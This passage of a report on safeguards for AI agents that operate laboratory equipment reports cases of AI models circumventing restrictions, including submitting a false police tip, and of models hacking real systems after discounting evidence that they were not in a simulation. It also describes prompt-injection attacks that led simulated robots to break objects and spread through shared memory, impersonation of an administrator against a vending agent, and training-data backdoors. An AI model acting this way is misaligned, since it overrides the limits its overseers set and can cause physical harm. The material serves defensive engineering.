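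The study also showed that damage can be permanent even if the agent recovers. In one task, the robot had to put a mug in the fridge, but the text included instructions to break a set of objects that included the mug. It broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, each time before trying to move it. Some robots then put away everything else. A laboratory robot could similarly empty an irreplaceable sample into the waste, then return to its task and appear to be working normally.

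The simulator allowed a robot to slice an egg it had already broken, so some runs received credit for work that would be impossible in a real kitchen. An impossible plan could likewise pass when commands are rehearsed in a simulated laboratory that does not track whether a flask is broken or empty.

### How one robot's input affected another

The system normally sent the model a single request for all the robots. The request described what each robot saw, and the model then chose an action for each in turn. When only the first of two robots saw the hostile text, the second performed harmful actions in all five runs, but when only the second saw it, the first never performed any. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the first robot's information coming before the second's in the request.

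The model also tended to assign the harmful work to the robot that had not seen the text, which averaged 2.0 harmful actions per run, compared with 0.6 for the robot that had. An investigator who removed the misbehaving robot and examined its camera would therefore find nothing wrong. Investigators have to trace the action back to the text that influenced it, even if another robot read that text.

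The researchers then sent the model a separate request for each robot. With this change, the second robot misbehaved in none of a new set of runs, down from three in five. The first robot still followed the text it had seen, and it now did all the harmful work itself.

Separate requests did not fully isolate the robots because the robots still shared a memory. After trying less successful versions, the researchers wrote a text that spread through this memory and led the second robot to perform a harmful action in one of five runs. In the other four, the robot's reasoning repeated the false information but its actions remained correct, so a monitor that checked only actions would have missed this warning sign.

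In the run where the second robot did act, it had already finished its assigned task. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest ending an agent's session as soon as its task is done, which would be an easy precaution in a laboratory too. They also suggest keeping agents' memories separate, but they did not test this, and separation would make it harder for agents to share useful information. A laboratory that divides work among several agents, as AutoDNA does, should at least know which agents can read one another's memories.

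These success rates are poor estimates for current laboratory agents, because GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, each condition with hostile text had only five runs, and the system had no filters. The researchers also inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so real signs would probably work less often. The finding about shared requests will probably hold for longer because it depends on how developers connect the robots, although a model that ignores the hostile text won't pass anything on.

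### What training against attacks has gained

Defences that perform well against a fixed set of attacks often fail when attackers adapt to them. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences tested, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority. Developers have responded by training their models against adaptive attackers.

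OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red against several defending models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In each round, GPT-Red could plant an instruction in one thing the defender would read, such as a web page, a file or a tool's reply. GPT-Red earned a reward if the defender followed the planted instruction, and the defender earned one if it ignored the instruction and finished the original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

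OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an exercise outside training, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition. These are large improvements over earlier models and suggest that the results for GPT-4o-mini are out of date.

GPT-5.6 did worse in harder tests, where it resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. These tests used groups of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of the training. Some of the attacks were chosen because they had worked especially well before, and grading errors made a perfect score impossible. Still, Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

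Results from outside OpenAI support the same conclusion. Damianakis and Psounis attacked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 repeatedly in each of 97 scenarios and succeeded in six. This is a low rate for a determined attacker, but a laboratory agent reads a lot of text. If 25 planted instructions each had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one would work about 64% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one version may resist similar ones, but the calculation shows how a small risk per attempt can become a large one over a year.

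GPT-Red also succeeded against an agent that managed physical goods, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office that took customers' messages, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and persuaded the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and cancel another customer's order. Better training might have helped, but so would identifying administrators by their accounts instead of their messages. In a laboratory, text that claims to come from the safety officer should likewise give the agent no extra permissions.

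Laboratory agents may also be less well protected than the overall figures indicate. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training with images and with attacks spread over several messages. An agent that reads labels through a camera and exchanges messages with an instrument all night faces both. A laboratory should prefer a model that has had adversarial training, but the remaining failures are a reason to also use command checks that do not rely on the agent.

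A compromised agent may suddenly change purpose, issuing commands for equipment that the task does not need or noting a danger that no sensor reported. This often happens soon after the agent reads something new, so both the wording of each text and the time the agent read it matter.

### Hidden triggers in the model

An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in the model before the laboratory starts using it. The model then works normally unless a particular pattern appears in its input. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that the name of a particular chemical could trigger a model that automates a laboratory to sabotage an experiment or create a physical hazard.

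The attacker plants the trigger through the model's training, so there may be no suspicious instruction for a filter or an investigator to find. Ordinary acceptance tests may also miss it. A laboratory that tests an agent with water and food colouring, for example, will not learn how it behaves when a procedure names the trigger chemical.

A small amount of corrupted training data may be enough to change a model. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a medical study in which a model trained on data containing 0.001% false information produced harmful content but still passed standard medical exams. They also cite research in which corrupting 1–5% of the examples used to teach a model which of two answers people prefer could change its behaviour significantly. The medical study did not involve a trigger, but it shows that a good exam score does not prove the training data were clean.

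A laboratory has little control over the training data of a large commercial model, but more over adapters, small files that adjust an existing model for a specialised job. Researchers have shown that a malicious adapter can carry a hidden trigger. A laboratory that downloads an adapter for writing liquid handler programs should therefore check it as carefully as a third-party driver or software package.

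Chaturvedi and colleagues found almost no science-specific tests for hidden triggers. They base their warning about laboratories on work in other fields, not on recorded incidents. Prompt injection is probably the more pressing problem for most laboratories, because an attacker may need only the ability to name a sample, whereas planting a hidden trigger requires influence over training. But hidden triggers are much harder to rule out, so independent physical limits are more valuable than questioning the model further.

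### Models that mistook real systems for a simulation

An agent can also cause harm without being attacked or misunderstanding its task. The best public evidence of this comes from cybersecurity tests and office work. None of the cases below involved a laboratory or its equipment.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

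Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One could also reasonably blame the testers, who gave the models false information and left the connection open. A human security tester given the same briefing might have carried on too, but Anthropic did not treat this as a full excuse. The assessment found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include a separate case that UK government testers reported.

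Anthropic was assessing its own models, so outside confirmation would be valuable. Other companies' models have shown the problem too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

Laboratory agents move between simulated and real equipment, and could mistake one for the other. In both AutoDNA and AlabOS, the same commands can run in a simulation or on the instruments, so an agent cannot tell from the commands alone which it is using.

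Suppose a team asks an agent to find out how a simulated heater responds to extreme settings, but the configuration file still contains the real heater's address. The agent requests the highest temperature the heater accepts. The heater warms slowly and its readings fluctuate, whereas a simulated one might return a preset value at once. A careful technician would stop and check whether the heater was real, but an agent that behaved like the models in Anthropic's tests might decide that the simulation was unusually realistic and continue.

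It is safer to give the simulation no network route to the equipment and no credentials that would work on it than to rely on telling the agent "this is real" or "this is a simulation". People make configuration errors, so that statement will sometimes be false. Without a route or working credentials, commands the agent issues in the simulation cannot heat real equipment, even if the agent is wrong about where it is.

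### Models that worked around restrictions

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a second account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

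In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Both reactions are understandable, but the police's objection matters more for a laboratory. The impact was small because of where the agent acted, and a laboratory can't count on that. Working around a blocked web form led to a false tip, but the same behavior with a blocked heater command could start a fire. A two-month delay would also be far too long for equipment that can become dangerous in minutes.

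Working around an obstacle is sometimes acceptable. If a cable fails and the agent switches to a second connection that it is allowed to use, most laboratories would be pleased. The behaviour is misaligned when the obstacle is a rule. A fault and a rule can look alike to the agent, because a tool server might return similar errors for a device that has stopped responding and for a temperature above the permitted limit.

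Laboratories can reduce this ambiguity by making refusals explicit. A message could state that the requested temperature exceeds a limit, that no other route is permitted, and that the agent must stop and ask a named person. A well-behaved agent would then know what to do. If an agent reads the message and then tries the command line, investigators can rule out that it mistook a rule for a fault. The message does not enforce the limit, so laboratories still need to close the other routes.

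Misalignment of this kind therefore shows up mainly in what the agent does after its request is refused. A log of only successful commands would not show it. The most useful records are the rejected requests, the time between attempts, and any change of account or connection.

### Telling the causes apart

Repeating the agent's decision can help an investigator distinguish the causes. For the heater that received a request for 90 °C instead of 60 °C, if the laboratory has kept everything the agent read, it can give the same material to the same version of the model 20 times, with the model connected only to a simulated heater.

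Suppose an agent requested 90 °C instead of 60 °C, and an investigator repeats the task 20 times with a simulated heater. If the agent requests 90 °C in only two of the runs, the original request was probably a mistake. If it requests 90 °C every time but returns to 60 °C when the investigator removes one document, that document is the cause. Someone then has to read it, because an author's typing error and an attacker's instruction could have the same effect. If the agent requests 90 °C only when the sample has a particular name, and the name is otherwise irrelevant to the task, the agent may have a hidden trigger. If it requests 90 °C only after the simulated heater refuses to run for longer, it may be working around that limit.

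This method can miss rare behaviour. If an agent makes a particular mistake once in 100 runs, 20 repetitions will fail to reproduce it about 82% of the time. The company that runs the model may also have replaced the version the laboratory used. The hardest problem is that an agent may act differently if it concludes that the heater is simulated, so safe behaviour in the repetition does not rule out that it behaved recklessly with the real one.

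## Setting limits and checking commands

An investigator may never find out whether a request to set a heater to 90 °C came from a mistake, an attacker or a misaligned agent, so the heater's protections have to work in all three cases. The protections that rely least on software are the most dependable. Physical design ranks first because no command can change it, followed by interlocks and safety controllers, limits inside devices, command checks and, last, instructions to the agent.

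*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice, based on experience running agents on real equipment at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. It recommends that laboratories not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries. If the firmware or control library does not enforce a limit, whoever writes the agent's tools should build the limit into those tools.

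| Protection | Example on a heater | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Physical design | An element too weak to overheat the sample | Heat escaping as fast as the designer assumed |
| Interlock | A thermal cutout with its own sensor | One sensor and one switch |
| Device limit | Firmware that refuses targets above 100 °C | Correct firmware, settings and main sensor |
| Command check | Software that simulates the heating step first | Correct rules, an accurate simulation and no route around the check |
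| Instruction | "Do not exceed 60 °C" in the agent's prompt | The agent understanding and following it |

The protections at the top of the table are also the crudest. A cutout that trips at 100 °C can prevent a fire, but it cannot protect a sample that spoils above 60 °C. A laboratory therefore needs several layers of protection.

### Physical design

Suppose a small heater warms a sample in a room at 20 °C. If T is the sample's temperature, u is the heater's power in watts and time is in seconds, an illustrative model of the heating is:

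dT/dt = −0.01(T − 20) + 0.02u

The first term is the heat lost to the room, which grows as the sample gets hotter, and the second is the heat from the element. At constant power, the temperature settles where the two terms cancel, at T = 20 + 2u. An agent that left a 100-watt element on would heat the sample to 220 °C, but a 30-watt element could not heat it above 80 °C.

If 80 °C is the highest safe temperature, fitting a 30-watt element keeps the sample within that limit no matter what command is sent or who sends it. But the sample would heat more slowly, taking about 110 seconds to reach 60 °C instead of 22. The protection also depends on the heat loss. If someone wrapped the sample in insulation that halved the loss, the same element could heat it to 140 °C, so the maximum temperature needs to be recalculated when the container changes.

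*Safe-SDL* lists limiting the available energy as one of several inherently safe designs. Another is to give equipment enough thermal mass that a complete cooling failure would not heat it beyond what its materials can withstand. Such designs matter most for processes that are too fast for a person to react to. For example, flash Joule heating passes a large electric current through a material and can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

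A laboratory can also choose not to connect the agent to a hazardous device. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. The oven that supplies the atoms has a separate power supply, and the agent has no interface to it. The agent's control system can reach another hazardous device, an oxygen valve, but software rejects any script that would operate it. A fault in that software could let a script operate the valve but not the oven.

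### Interlocks and safety controllers

An interlock should leave the equipment safe even when the interlock itself fails. On a laser enclosure, for example, a switch on the door can carry the current that holds a shutter open. When someone opens the door, the current stops and a spring closes the shutter, blocking the beam. A broken wire, which is a common fault, has the same effect.

After a heater's cutout trips, it should keep the power off until a person has inspected the heater and reset the cutout. If the cutout reset automatically, an agent that kept retrying could repeatedly heat the sample to the trip point.

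The trip point has to be low enough to prevent harm but high enough that the cutout does not trip during normal work. If it does, staff may start to bypass it. In *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues describe a visit to the Berlinguette Lab at the University of British Columbia, where staff had stopped using safety sensors because of malfunctions and the possibility of frequent false alarms.

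Some hazards need a response from several devices at once. If a reactor overheats, the right response may be to stop the reagent pump and turn off the heater while keeping the cooling water running. A safety controller can coordinate this, but its program may contain errors, and intruders may be able to change it, as the Triton attack showed.

Engineers keep these programs small so that they can check them thoroughly. *Safe-SDL* describes a robot architecture called Safe-ROS, which states its safety requirements in formal logic. One requirement might be that the robot stops within a fixed time whenever an obstacle comes too close. A program called a model checker checks whether any possible sequence of inputs would make a model of the controller break the requirement. If none would, the model checker has proved that the model meets the requirement, but the proof usually does not cover the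 sensor drivers or the network. The robot could still hit someone if dirt on its scanner hid them.

### Limits inside devices and drivers

A limit in a device's firmware stops many simple errors, but it usually covers only that device. Wattoo and colleagues point out that a robot arm may reject a position that would drive it into the ground and still accept one that would make it hit another arm.

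Limits on values also miss commands that are harmful because of their timing. Switching a heater on and off several times a second could wear out its relay even if every setting is valid. Du and colleagues recommend limiting how often an agent can send commands and letting an operator override it immediately.

Du and colleagues also recommend giving agents a few high-level commands instead of many low-level ones. To take an X-ray image, the agent would send one command with the locations and step size, and reviewed code would then move the motors, control the shutter and collect the data. The agent could not omit closing the shutter because it would not be a separate command. *PUDA* (2026) describes control software for self-driving laboratories that applies the same principle. The agent combines named commands into procedures but cannot rewrite the hardware control code during an experiment.

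This makes agents less flexible, so Du and colleagues keep low-level access as an exception for setup and diagnosis. A laboratory should turn this access off before an unattended run.

QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) applies each device's declared bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the AI model. This is the right design, but elmerdata.ai's blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* found no public conformance tests or independent security evaluation of MHS. A laboratory should therefore test the limits itself by temporarily lowering a limit, then requesting a harmless value just outside it through each route the agent can use.

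### Calculating a safe heater power

A fixed power limit has to be low because the safe power depends on the temperature. With the example heater, 100 watts is harmless for a few seconds at 20 °C, but at 79 °C it would heat the sample past 80 °C in less than a second.

*Safe-SDL* proposes using control barrier functions, which adjust the permitted command as conditions change. The designer first chooses a function h that measures the margin of safety. The safe set S contains every state x of the equipment in which this margin is zero or more:

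S = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

For the heater, the state is the temperature T, and the margin is h = 80 − T. Equipment with several limits has a margin function for each and must satisfy all the limits at once.

The controller then restricts how fast the margin can shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The designer also chooses the positive constant γ. If γ = 0.05, the margin can shrink by at most 5% of its current size per second. At the limit, the margin is zero, so the temperature may not rise. Equipment that starts in the safe set and always meets this condition will stay in it.

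The heater's margin shrinks as fast as its temperature rises, so the condition becomes:

−0.01(T − 20) + 0.02u ≤ 0.05(80 − T)

This simplifies to u ≤ 190 − 2T. Suppose the sample is at 70 °C and the agent requests 100 watts:

- The margin is 10 °C, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 °C per second.
- The sample loses 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 °C per second to the room, so the heater may supply 1 °C per second.
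- Each watt supplies 0.02 °C per second, so the highest permitted power is 50 watts.

The controller cuts the request from 100 watts to 50. It always chooses the permitted power closest to the request, so it would not change a request for 40 watts. It would allow 100 watts at any temperature up to 45 °C. At 80 °C, it would allow only 30 watts, just enough to replace the heat lost to the room.

A larger γ allows full power for longer but then requires a sharper cut. If γ were 0.2, the controller would not reduce a 100-watt request until the sample reached about 73 °C, which could be too late for a heater that responds slowly. If γ were 0.01, the controller would allow exactly 30 watts at every temperature, like the weaker element.

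The calculation relies on an accurate temperature reading. If the sensor sticks at 70 °C, the controller will keep calculating a margin of 10 °C and allowing 50 watts. The real temperature will pass 80 °C after about 22 seconds and settle at 20 + 2 × 50 = 120 °C, while the log shows a steady 70 °C. So the heater still needs an independent cutout with its own sensor.

The model of the heater can also be wrong. Suppose a reaction in the sample adds 0.8 °C per second. At 80 °C, the sample loses only 0.6 °C per second to the room, so it keeps getting hotter even with the heater off. Then h is not a valid control barrier function, because the definition requires every safe state to have at least one available control action that meets the condition. The laboratory would have to add cooling or use a smaller batch.

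### Checking commands against rules

A barrier function corrects a command while it is running. A command check can stop it beforehand and can use information from several devices.

Wattoo and colleagues published an early example, RABIT, in 2024. They built it for the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, to catch programming mistakes by people rather than AI agents. They gathered its rules from the laboratory's researchers, its scripts and three months of recorded commands. Eleven rules were general, such as not moving an arm into a device whose door is closed. Four were specific to the Hein Lab, such as adding liquid to a container only if it already holds a solid.

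RABIT tracks the state of each device, such as whether a door is open or an arm is holding something. It intercepts every command and checks that the required conditions hold. After the command runs, it compares the devices' actual state with the expected one. If either check fails, it stops the experiment. Wattoo and colleagues note that stopping can itself be dangerous, for instance if it leaves an arm holding a volatile substance where someone could bump into it.

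To test RABIT, a colleague acted as an inexperienced programmer and introduced 16 bugs into experiment scripts. The test used inexpensive robot arms and cardboard or toy versions of the other devices. RABIT initially caught 8 of the 16 bugs. After the team modified it, it caught 12, including all six that could have broken expensive equipment. With a simulator that checked the arm's path, it caught 13, or 81%. RABIT raised no false alarms.

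Wattoo and colleagues warn that RABIT would not necessarily catch 81% of bugs in ordinary use. The last two figures probably overstate its performance because the team had already seen the bugs when they improved it.

RABIT did not detect that an arm had failed to pick up a vial, because the gripper had no pressure sensor, and the experiment continued without the vial. It also missed a collision between two arms. When the team converted the arms' positions to a shared coordinate system, the average error was 3 centimetres, too large to predict collisions reliably. The team instead let only one arm move at a time or gave each arm its own space. Both solutions limit what the arms can do, but neither needs such precise coordinates.

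The rules and device descriptions can contain errors too. One Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment for RABIT, and the team spent another four hours correcting the entries. One location had a minus sign instead of a plus. An error like this could let a command that causes a collision pass the check, so a second person should review the rules and descriptions.

Checks should also account for physical conditions that the software does not record. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of plate sealers, whose metal parts can stay hot after use, so a correct procedure may be unsafe if the next step starts too soon. A command check could require a waiting time, but a temperature sensor would be better because cooling times vary.

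### Simulating a command before it runs

A step can pass through a dangerous state even if it starts and ends in safe ones. *Safe-SDL* proposes simulating the whole step before equipment carries it out. The software first reserves the equipment and records its current state, then runs the simulation and rejects the step if any predicted state is unsafe. If the step passes, the equipment carries it out, and the software checks that the result matches the prediction.

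In one case that *Safe-SDL* describes, an AI planner proposed adding all of a catalyst at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the software rejected the command. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the software accepted. The case shows how a check can lead an agent to a safer plan, but not whether the simulation was accurate, because nobody ran the original command.

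An agent that writes its own programs is harder to check, because one program may contain a very large number of hardware operations. The trapped-ion system that Wang and colleagues built lets the agent write whatever code it likes but controls whether the code can run. A gate between the agent and the control system handles each script as follows:

1. It screens the script's text for forbidden types of code.
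2. It runs the script in a simulation on a separate computer, which lists every operation the hardware would perform.
3. It compares each value, such as a frequency or voltage, with the limits the operator has set for that device.
4. If everything passes, it issues a token that authorises this exact script to run once.

The gate blocks any script that exceeds a limit. If a script uses a device with no set limits, or the simulation is inconclusive, the gate blocks the script until a person has reviewed it. The automatic decision does not use a language model, so text that misleads the agent cannot make the gate relax a limit. The token prevents the agent from getting approval for one script and then running another, but it does not guarantee that conditions in the room have stayed the same.

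Wang and colleagues tested the gate with 1,932 scripts, many of them written to bypass it. The gate rejected every direct attempt to exceed a limit the operator had set, and it approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in the set. If these calibration scripts are typical of normal work, the true rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5%. A low rate matters for safety as well as convenience, because researchers have less reason to bypass a check that rarely blocks legitimate work.

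Wang and colleagues plan to close some of the remaining gaps and consider others the operator's responsibility. They designed the gate for an agent that makes mistakes or reads misleading text, and they do not claim that it would resist a determined attacker. They mainly propose replacing the list of forbidden code with a list of permitted code, so that the gate blocks anything not on the list. This would probably also block some legitimate scripts.

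The operator's limits must also cover combinations of devices. For example, several lasers could each stay within their own limit but together deliver too much power to one spot. The hazard assessment should identify such combinations, since the gate enforces only the limits the operator sets.

Limits also need protection after approval. When Liu and colleagues ran their agent on a chemical analysis instrument, the software refused 12 of the agent's requests in the first 52 minutes, including one to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent. But about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher wanted to raise its limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so someone wrote the new limit directly into the campaign record.

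The change was harmless, but it bypassed the approval process. A laboratory should provide a quick, traceable way to change a limit, because people under time pressure will otherwise find their own way around the process. When the laboratory tightens a limit, it should also cancel any approvals it gave under the old one.

### Instructions to the agent

Instructions are the weakest protection because they work only if the agent follows them, so the software has to refuse requests that exceed the limits. Telling the agent about the limits still helps, because an agent that follows them will waste less time on requests that the software would refuse. *EAA* (2026), which describes agents for X-ray microscopes, builds range checks for motor positions into the agent's tools, much as dos Reis and Dravid did for electron microscopes.

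Instructions can also cover matters that are hard to express as numbers, such as stopping if a sample looks unusual. When a written rule can be made precise, it is safer to turn it into a check. *LabGuard* (2026) presents software that translates laboratory rules from ordinary language into checks on a robot's actions. The software has worked only in a virtual laboratory, without real sensor noise or calibration errors. A translation error could produce a check that permits what the rule forbids, so a person would need to test each check.

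### An agent in the loop or a fixed script

Some tasks no longer need an agent once it has worked out how to do them. One example is returning QuEra's lasers to their required frequency. After a disturbance, a laser can settle at the wrong frequency and still appear to be working normally. An expert needed 5 to 10 minutes to correct this, and sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night.

QuEra let Claude experiment on a test system with about $0.7 million of equipment, within limits that people had set. Claude wrote a program that identifies the type of disturbance, corrects the laser and checks the result against an independent wavelength reference. The finished program runs without an AI model.

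QuEra tested the system 100 times on each of seven types of disturbance. It restored the correct frequency in 695 of 700 trials, usually within seconds and always within about 14 seconds, and correctly reported failure in the other five. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times on its own during the pilot, and the system recovered it every time. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review by the software company noze, QuEra's earlier handwritten program succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

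These results come from QuEra itself, and the 700 trials do not show how the program would handle a disturbance outside the seven types tested. The 43 natural failures are reassuring because nobody chose them in advance, but they all happened on one test system.

Engineers can read and test a fixed program and keep an approved version that no one can change without review. The program does not read labels or articles while running, so prompt injection cannot redirect it. However, a compromised agent could put harmful code in a program it writes. The program could also send commands too fast for a person to follow, so it needs the same device limits as the agent.

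QuEra kept the agent in the loop for a different task, adjusting twelve settings that affect the stability of the laser's frequency. The agent tried about 12,500 combinations, and the system detected and reversed every change that made the laser lose its frequency. With the final settings, the laser ran for about 19 hours without losing its frequency, whereas before it had lost it 1.6 times per hour.

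This worked well because a bad setting did little harm and the system could undo it. The same approach would not be suitable for heating an irreplaceable sample. It is sensible to let an agent explore on inexpensive materials or a test system, then have people review the program it produces before it runs on anything valuable. If the program meets a condition it does not recognise, it should put the equipment in a safe state and call a person.

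### Why equipment limits do not protect the result

A run can stay within every equipment limit and still produce a wrong result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their gate would approve a meaningless experiment if all its values were within bounds.

The limits can change an experiment's result. With the barrier function in place, an agent that requested a constant 100 watts would heat the example sample from 20 °C to 75 °C in about 52 seconds instead of 32. This would matter in an experiment on the effects of heating rate. The record should therefore include the power the heater actually delivered, and the controller should notify the agent whenever it changes a request.

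*Safe-SDL* describes a more serious failure in which an AI-directed synthesis made both the intended product and an unexpected one of the same mass. The standard mass measurement could not distinguish them, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The laboratory later added a second analysis, nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules of the same mass by their structure.

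Sometimes the equipment works properly but measures something other than what the researchers intended. elmerdata.ai reports that Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory automation company, measured more than 9,000 small doses of liquid to study how precisely its equipment dispensed them. About a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created six faults, such as a missing plate, and their system blocked all six before any device moved. But an agent's choices can also affect what a result means. In a later run, the agent decided that a curve fitted its data too poorly. It threw the plate away, halved the highest concentration and repeated the experiment on a new plate without asking anyone. The researchers had designed it to make such decisions, and an expert might well have done the same. But an agent that repeats experiments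 until the curve looks right could discard evidence that its hypothesis is wrong.

The laboratory therefore needs separate limits to keep its results valid. Before a run, it can decide which conditions the agent may change, how much of each sample the agent may use and when the agent may repeat a measurement. The laboratory should also keep the data from every attempt, even those the agent rejected, and include control samples with known results.

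Choosing what to measure needs the same care. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the agent compared ways of making a dye. Two of the methods used up nearly all the starting material but made much less dye than the best method. An agent that judged success by how much starting material was used up would have chosen badly. Three chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the dye, and the team confirmed it by making a pure sample for comparison.

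Where possible, the final check should use an instrument that the agent cannot adjust. When QuEra made such a check on its laser, the agent's settings matched an expert's across most of the range. The check also revealed a source of noise in the expert's settings that the usual instruments had not detected.

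## Access, human approval and legal duties

QuEra could trust the final measurement of its laser because the agent could not adjust the measuring instrument. A laboratory can apply the same separation to all its equipment by deciding which computers can reach each device, which accounts may command it and which actions need a person's approval.

### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. It groups equipment with similar security needs into zones. Zones may communicate only through conduits, which are channels whose traffic the owner lists and controls.

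Part 3-2 of the series, published in 2020, requires owners to separate control equipment from office systems. They must also separate safety equipment from everything else, or else treat the whole zone as safety equipment. The standard recommends further zones for wireless devices, temporary connections and devices that connect from outside. The bench with the hotplate, robot arm and dosing device might be divided like this:

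| Zone | What is in it | What may cross its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent and its working files | Tool calls to the control zone, and traffic to the AI company if the model runs there |
| Control | Tool server, scheduler, database and drivers | Listed commands to each instrument |
| Instruments | Hotplate, arm and dosing device | Readings back to the control zone |
| Safety | Safety controller and its sensors | Status reports out, nothing in |
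| Service | Manufacturers' laptops and modems | A connection to one instrument during a booked visit |

The tool server belongs in the control zone because an agent with command-line access might otherwise read the equipment credentials it holds. This layout also prevents a misaligned agent from bypassing the tool server after a refusal. If the agent's computer has no connection to the hotplate, for example, the agent cannot operate the hotplate from the command line.

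A conduit between zones that carries valid heating requests will also carry a request for 90 °C, so the laboratory still needs limits on requested values. The drawing of the zones may also be wrong. The intruders who shut down the turbine at the smaller Polish plant came through a wind farm, over a mobile network that nobody at the plant would have drawn. An inspector should compare the drawing with the traffic on the network.

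IEC 62443 also defines four security levels, which suit agents less well. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse and level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means. Levels 3 and 4 assume sophisticated attackers who know industrial equipment, with extensive resources at level 4. An attacker might compromise an agent by means as simple as a sentence on a sample label, but the agent may have read every equipment manual in the laboratory and so have the knowledge assumed at levels 3 and 4.

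Buyers should check what the lower levels leave out. In the 2013 edition of part 3-3, a level 1 system has to identify people but not software. Software must prove its identity from level 2 up, but each program needs its own identity only from level 3 up. A supplier could therefore truthfully describe a product as level 2 even if it can't tell an agent from a maintenance script.

### Separate accounts and short permissions

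QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* describes treating an AI agent like a strong engineer who has just joined the team, giving it "context before access". The comparison is only partly helpful because an agent, unlike an engineer, can work as several copies at once. noze reports that QuEra's laser project used a fresh instance of Claude for each of four roles. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the live laser and one read the log.

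Only the agent instance that runs the script needs credentials for the laser. If each role has its own account, a compromised instance that reads logs cannot move the laser directly. It could still mislead the next instance through its notes, so something other than an agent has to check the script before it runs.

Permissions should also end when the work does. For a six-hour run, the laboratory could give the agent a 15-minute permission that covers three named devices, and the scheduler could renew it for as long as the run is active. If the agent's credentials leaked the next day, they would no longer work.

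Waiting for a permission to expire is too slow to serve as an emergency stop. An agent whose permission has just been renewed could go on sending commands for another 15 minutes, and a small heater can boil the liquid in a flask in less time. If permissions are very short, however, a fault in the server that renews them would cut the agent off in the middle of a step. Cooling that a reaction needs should therefore run in the instrument or the safety controller, where it doesn't depend on a permission.

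A stricter design authorises each operation separately, as Wang and colleagues' trapped-ion system does with tokens. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* adds that for highly sensitive actions, a person, rather than the software, issues the token. This is a good way to divide authority because the agent cannot decide which kind of approval it needs.

Agents can also affect equipment by asking people to act for them. At Tetsuwan Scientific, when a camera detected bubbles in a tube, the system sent an operator a Slack message asking them to carry the plate to a centrifuge and back, according to elmerdata.ai. That request was sensible, but a compromised agent could send a similar message asking someone to prop open a guard or reset a cutout. Staff should refuse any agent's request to do something the agent isn't permitted to do itself.

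### Four kinds of authority

An account that can "use the plate reader" may hold several different powers. elmerdata.ai separates the judgement that a measurement is good enough, the authority to use up a fresh plate, and the power to change an experimental parameter. For setting permissions, it helps to distinguish four kinds of action:

- **Reading** collects information that already exists, such as the current temperature.
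- **Operating** makes a device move, heat or measure.
- **Spending** uses up something the laboratory can't get back, such as reagent, sample or instrument time.
- **Changing the experiment** alters what the result will mean, for example through a new concentration range or a different rule for discarding data.

According to elmerdata.ai, a command labelled "read" may start a measurement that consumes material or exposes a specimen to light. A laboratory that pre-approves every read command in the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) could therefore let an agent bleach a sample. The laboratory should classify each command by all its physical effects, whatever the software calls it.

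An agent's resource use needs its own limit because an action that looks cautious can still be wasteful. When a bubble error occurred in Genentech's test, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Every retry was within the liquid handler's limits. Allowing only one retry per well would have brought in a person sooner, and the person knew to move to a clean well and mix less.

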